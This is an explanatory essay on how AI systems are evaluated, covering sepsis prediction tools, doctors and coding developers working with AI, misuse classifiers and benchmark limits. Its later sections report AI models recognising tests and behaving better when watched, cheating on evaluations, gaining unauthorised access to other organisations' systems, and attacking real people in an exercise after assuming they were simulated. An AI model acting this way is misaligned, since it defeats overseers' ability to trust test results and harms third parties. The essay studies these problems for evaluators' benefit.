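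Much of the gap between the two AUCs came from the definition of a correct prediction. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The software could therefore score well by flagging patients doctors were about to treat anyway. Singh thought this definition was of little use to hospitals, though he did not think Epic's analysis was wrong.

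Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would probably raise precision, but it could only increase the share of cases the software missed, which was already 67%.

In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, and this time the independent results were about as good or better. The table shows how the software performed in each health system at the score threshold needed to find 60% of sepsis cases there.

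| Health system | AUC | Patients with sepsis | Score needed | False alert rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 20% |

MetroHealth's false alert rate was a third of Oregon's, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct because sepsis was much rarer among its patients. The thresholds also varied widely, so a hospital that copied Michigan's score of 14 or Emory's 37 could get a very different alarm from the one it expected.

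Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using scores from that period. In Michigan these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. Counting them as misses lowers the share of cases the software found there from 60% to 42%. Evaluators of live facial recognition must also decide whether to leave out people whose faces the software never processes or count them as misses.

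In August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version, so a hospital that cites the newer results should check which version it has.

### Doctors working with a chatbot

A chatbot's own test score can also be a poor guide to what people achieve with it. For *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, from 100 real cases in which doctors had asked specialists for written advice. They then had 101 American general physicians write treatment plans for six cases each: two without AI, two with access to the chatbot GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked.

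Doctors scored higher when they could use AI, and the difference was larger among those who used it. But they still scored below leading models working alone. On average they had fewer than two exchanges with the chatbot per case, and they often left out good recommendations it gave them. If they had included those recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual answers and the AI's.

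The scoring may explain part of the gap, because a plan lost marks for omitting an appropriate step and doctors may not write down everything they would do for a real patient. The trial is also weak evidence about patients who consult a chatbot at home, because they are less able than doctors to recognise bad advice.

Other trials have had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises one in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a second, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but doctors working with AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone.

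The doctors in the NOHARM trial often failed to follow good advice, which is equivalent to a wrong override. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) covers the opposite error, following bad advice. Its 46 physicians made 736 pairs of decisions about skin conditions without being told that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. This let the study measure how they responded to bad advice, and a police force can do the same by inserting known wrong matches. The study reports that the doctors became more accurate overall but also relied on the model when they shouldn't have.

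Those two findings are compatible because the model was usually right. It answered about 86% of the eligible questions correctly. Suppose, with invented figures, that doctors alone are right 70% of the time. With AI, they are right 90% of the time when its answer is correct and 40% when it is wrong. Their overall accuracy rises to

0.86 × 90% + 0.14 × 40% ≈ 83%,

even though the AI has made them much worse on the questions it gets wrong. A trial that reports only average accuracy would miss this, and a hospital might then remove other checks that had been catching those errors.

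### Coding tools and the problem of finding a comparison

Police facial recognition still lacks a randomised trial of benefit, but software development has one. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran it for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned by computer to allow or forbid AI use. The developers defined the tasks before the assignment, so they could not make AI look productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces.

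In one trial, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. A survey of these developers would therefore have shown a large benefit, even though AI slowed them down. Police commanders' impressions of how much officer time the cameras save deserve the same caution.

The tools in that trial are now long out of date. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results alongside the earlier figure (METR, 2026).

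| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the later estimates unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

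A trial understates the benefit of AI if developers hold back tasks that AI speeds up. In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves 4 hours out of 20, or 20%. If the developer keeps two of those four out of the trial, the measured saving is 2 hours out of 16, or 12.5%.

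The randomised watchlist trial suggested for the Met would have a similar weakness. It would keep everyone wanted for serious violence on the live list, so it could not measure the benefit of finding the people the public most wants caught. That limitation may be acceptable, but evaluators should then state that the results cover only less serious offences. METR's experience is also a reason to run a trial early, before staff come to depend on the technology and refuse to work without it.

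In METR's later study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants had eight hours to speed up the same program, which trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design stops people from choosing their tasks, but it covers only one task. Because nobody worked without AI, it measures only the gain from a better model, much as the Croydon figures may measure only the change from camera vans to fixed cameras.

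### Screening millions of conversations

AI companies use classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to find and block attempts to misuse their chatbots. Serious misuse is probably rare, so the precision formula matters more here than it does for police facial recognition. The table assumes that one conversation in 100,000 involves serious misuse, that the classifier catches 95% of those, and that the company screens 10 million conversations.

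| Harmless conversations flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 270,000 | 95 | 37 | 72% |

The first row uses the College of Policing's limit for false alerts, and the last uses the Met's actual rate in 2026. Even if a classifier wrongly flagged only one harmless conversation in 1,000, more than 99% of its flags here would be wrong.

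A second check that keeps 90% of the correct flags in the first row and only 1% of the false ones would leave about 86 correct and 100 false flags, raising precision to 46%. But if both checks use similar models, they may make the same mistakes, in which case the second will remove a smaller share of the false flags than it did in its own tests.

Whether low precision is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. Blocking a harmless question usually does less damage than stopping an innocent person in the street, while missing a request for help with a weapon could be disastrous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the company gave its classifiers a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking, and accepted that they would block some harmless requests. Reporting such a policy as an accuracy figure would hide the trade-off between blocking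 harmless requests and missing dangerous ones.

Anthropic has also published counts from a search for a much rarer event, its own models gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access. A Claude model then reviewed those, and the search ended with four incidents, all of which the company already knew about.

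The first stage was meant to flag broadly, so its low precision (one incident per 2.3 million flags) is not a useful measure of quality. The number of missed incidents matters far more. The four known cases work as a tiny seeded test, and the scan found all of them. However, the true detection rate could still be as low as 47%, since a search with that rate would find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic's first, smaller search had missed the fourth incident because it left out some transcripts that also had internet access.

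UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested a monitor designed to detect models cheating in evaluations. Its staff identified examples of cheating by hand and used them to estimate how much cheating the monitor missed. This is a good method, but the estimate may be too low, because the staff may also have missed cheating that was too subtle for the monitor to detect. Police can avoid this problem by recruiting the people they put on the watchlist, and AI developers can avoid it by planting examples of cheating.

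### Tasks without an answer key

A seeded test of facial recognition needs only a barcode on each volunteer's badge to establish the right answer. To test an AI system for sepsis, hospitals first have to agree on a definition of sepsis. Advice to patients is even harder to score, because several answers may be good and a fluent answer may leave out something vital. Wu and colleagues collected 12,747 expert ratings of possible actions to score 100 medical cases, or about 127 ratings per case.

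Developers often have one language model grade another to save effort. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested such graders on whether a medical chatbot's reply to a patient was complete. Their AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, so the worst did no better than chance. To catch 90% of the incomplete replies, clinicians would still have had to read more than 90% of all replies.

The graders could also reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. When a model and a clinician agreed that a reply was incomplete, they named the same main omission only 24.6% of the time and had entirely different concerns 30.2% of the time. An evaluator who counted matching verdicts would overstate the agreement, and a developer who fixed the omissions the model named would often fix the wrong thing.

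A general-purpose model also has no single error rate. A face matcher does one task, so a few numbers measured at a known threshold describe it fairly well. A chatbot may draft a letter for one user and advise another about chest pain, and a good result on the first task is almost no evidence about the second. The METR trial likewise tested experienced people working on code they knew well, and its paper cautions against applying the result to other settings. An organisation that wants to use a general-purpose model has to choose the tasks that matter to it and test the model on those.

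### Models that suspect a test

A face matcher can't detect that it is being tested, so it processes a volunteer's face exactly as it would a stranger's, although the officers around it may behave better when they know somebody is watching. Language models, by contrast, can detect clues that a situation is artificial, and the written reasoning of recent models often includes remarks about this.

Anthropic examines its models' internal activity for signs that they are treating a situation as a test and that this affects a meaningful choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, it found such signs in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, so nobody can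 work out how far to adjust the audit results. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within months.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which telling a model it was being tested changed its behaviour. The author gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut built in as a trap. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The author did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and tested only this one change to the prompt because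 such measurements are expensive.

In an OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results if the stated purpose was correct and worsened them if it was wrong. A model that guesses the purpose wrongly may therefore fail a test of something it does well in practice.

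Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. During a security exercise in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who were not part of it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the scenario in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think nothing is real.

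Evaluators rely heavily on a model's written reasoning to notice any of this, and that may become harder. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

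Evaluators could mix test cases into a model's ordinary work and make them as similar to it as possible, which would be the closest equivalent to walking volunteers through a real crowd. They could also track the gap between test results and real use, as OpenAI has started to do. Neither method proves that a model can't distinguish tests from real use, so a safety test of a language model needs an extra check that a street test of a camera doesn't.

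### What benchmarks are good for

Field trials are too slow and expensive to be the only kind of test. Wu and colleagues ran 45 language models and four specialised medical tools through the same benchmark. Testing each one in a separate trial with 101 doctors would have required nearly 5,000 doctors, and developers would have replaced many of the models before the results were ready.

The benchmark was also good at separating bad systems from better ones. Among the 24 systems in the main analysis, the share of cases with potentially severe errors ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. A hospital could use these results to reject the worst systems before exposing patients to them.

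A benchmark can be rerun, so researchers can also test it for weaknesses. Wu and colleagues kept some cases private to check whether models had memorised the published ones. Scores on the public and private cases correlated closely (0.95). When the researchers trained two models on the public cases, those models scored almost perfectly on them but not on the private ones, and no other model showed this pattern. The researchers also reworded cases in ways that shouldn't have changed the advice, and every model did worse. That is useful to know before real patients describe their symptoms in their own words.

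A benchmark also may not measure what its name suggests. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that some apparent failures of health chatbots to judge how urgently a patient needs care come partly from how researchers pose the questions. UK AISI has found that models can also get a good score by cheating. Tests also become less useful as models improve. The leading models have already saturated older tests of medical knowledge, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

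For these reasons, a bad benchmark result is usually more informative than a good one. Software that can't match clear portraits probably won't recognise people in a crowd, where even software that passes the portrait test may fail. The exception is when the test itself causes the failure, because the format is odd or the model misidentifies the test's purpose, so evaluators should read a sample of the failures before they reject a system.

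A buyer should also repeat part of the benchmark on the finished product, since that is the version doctors will use. Wu and colleagues typed a subset of their cases into medical AI products by hand, and wherever they could compare, the scores were lower than in automated tests run through a direct connection to the system. The tests were up to two months apart, so updates may explain some of the difference.
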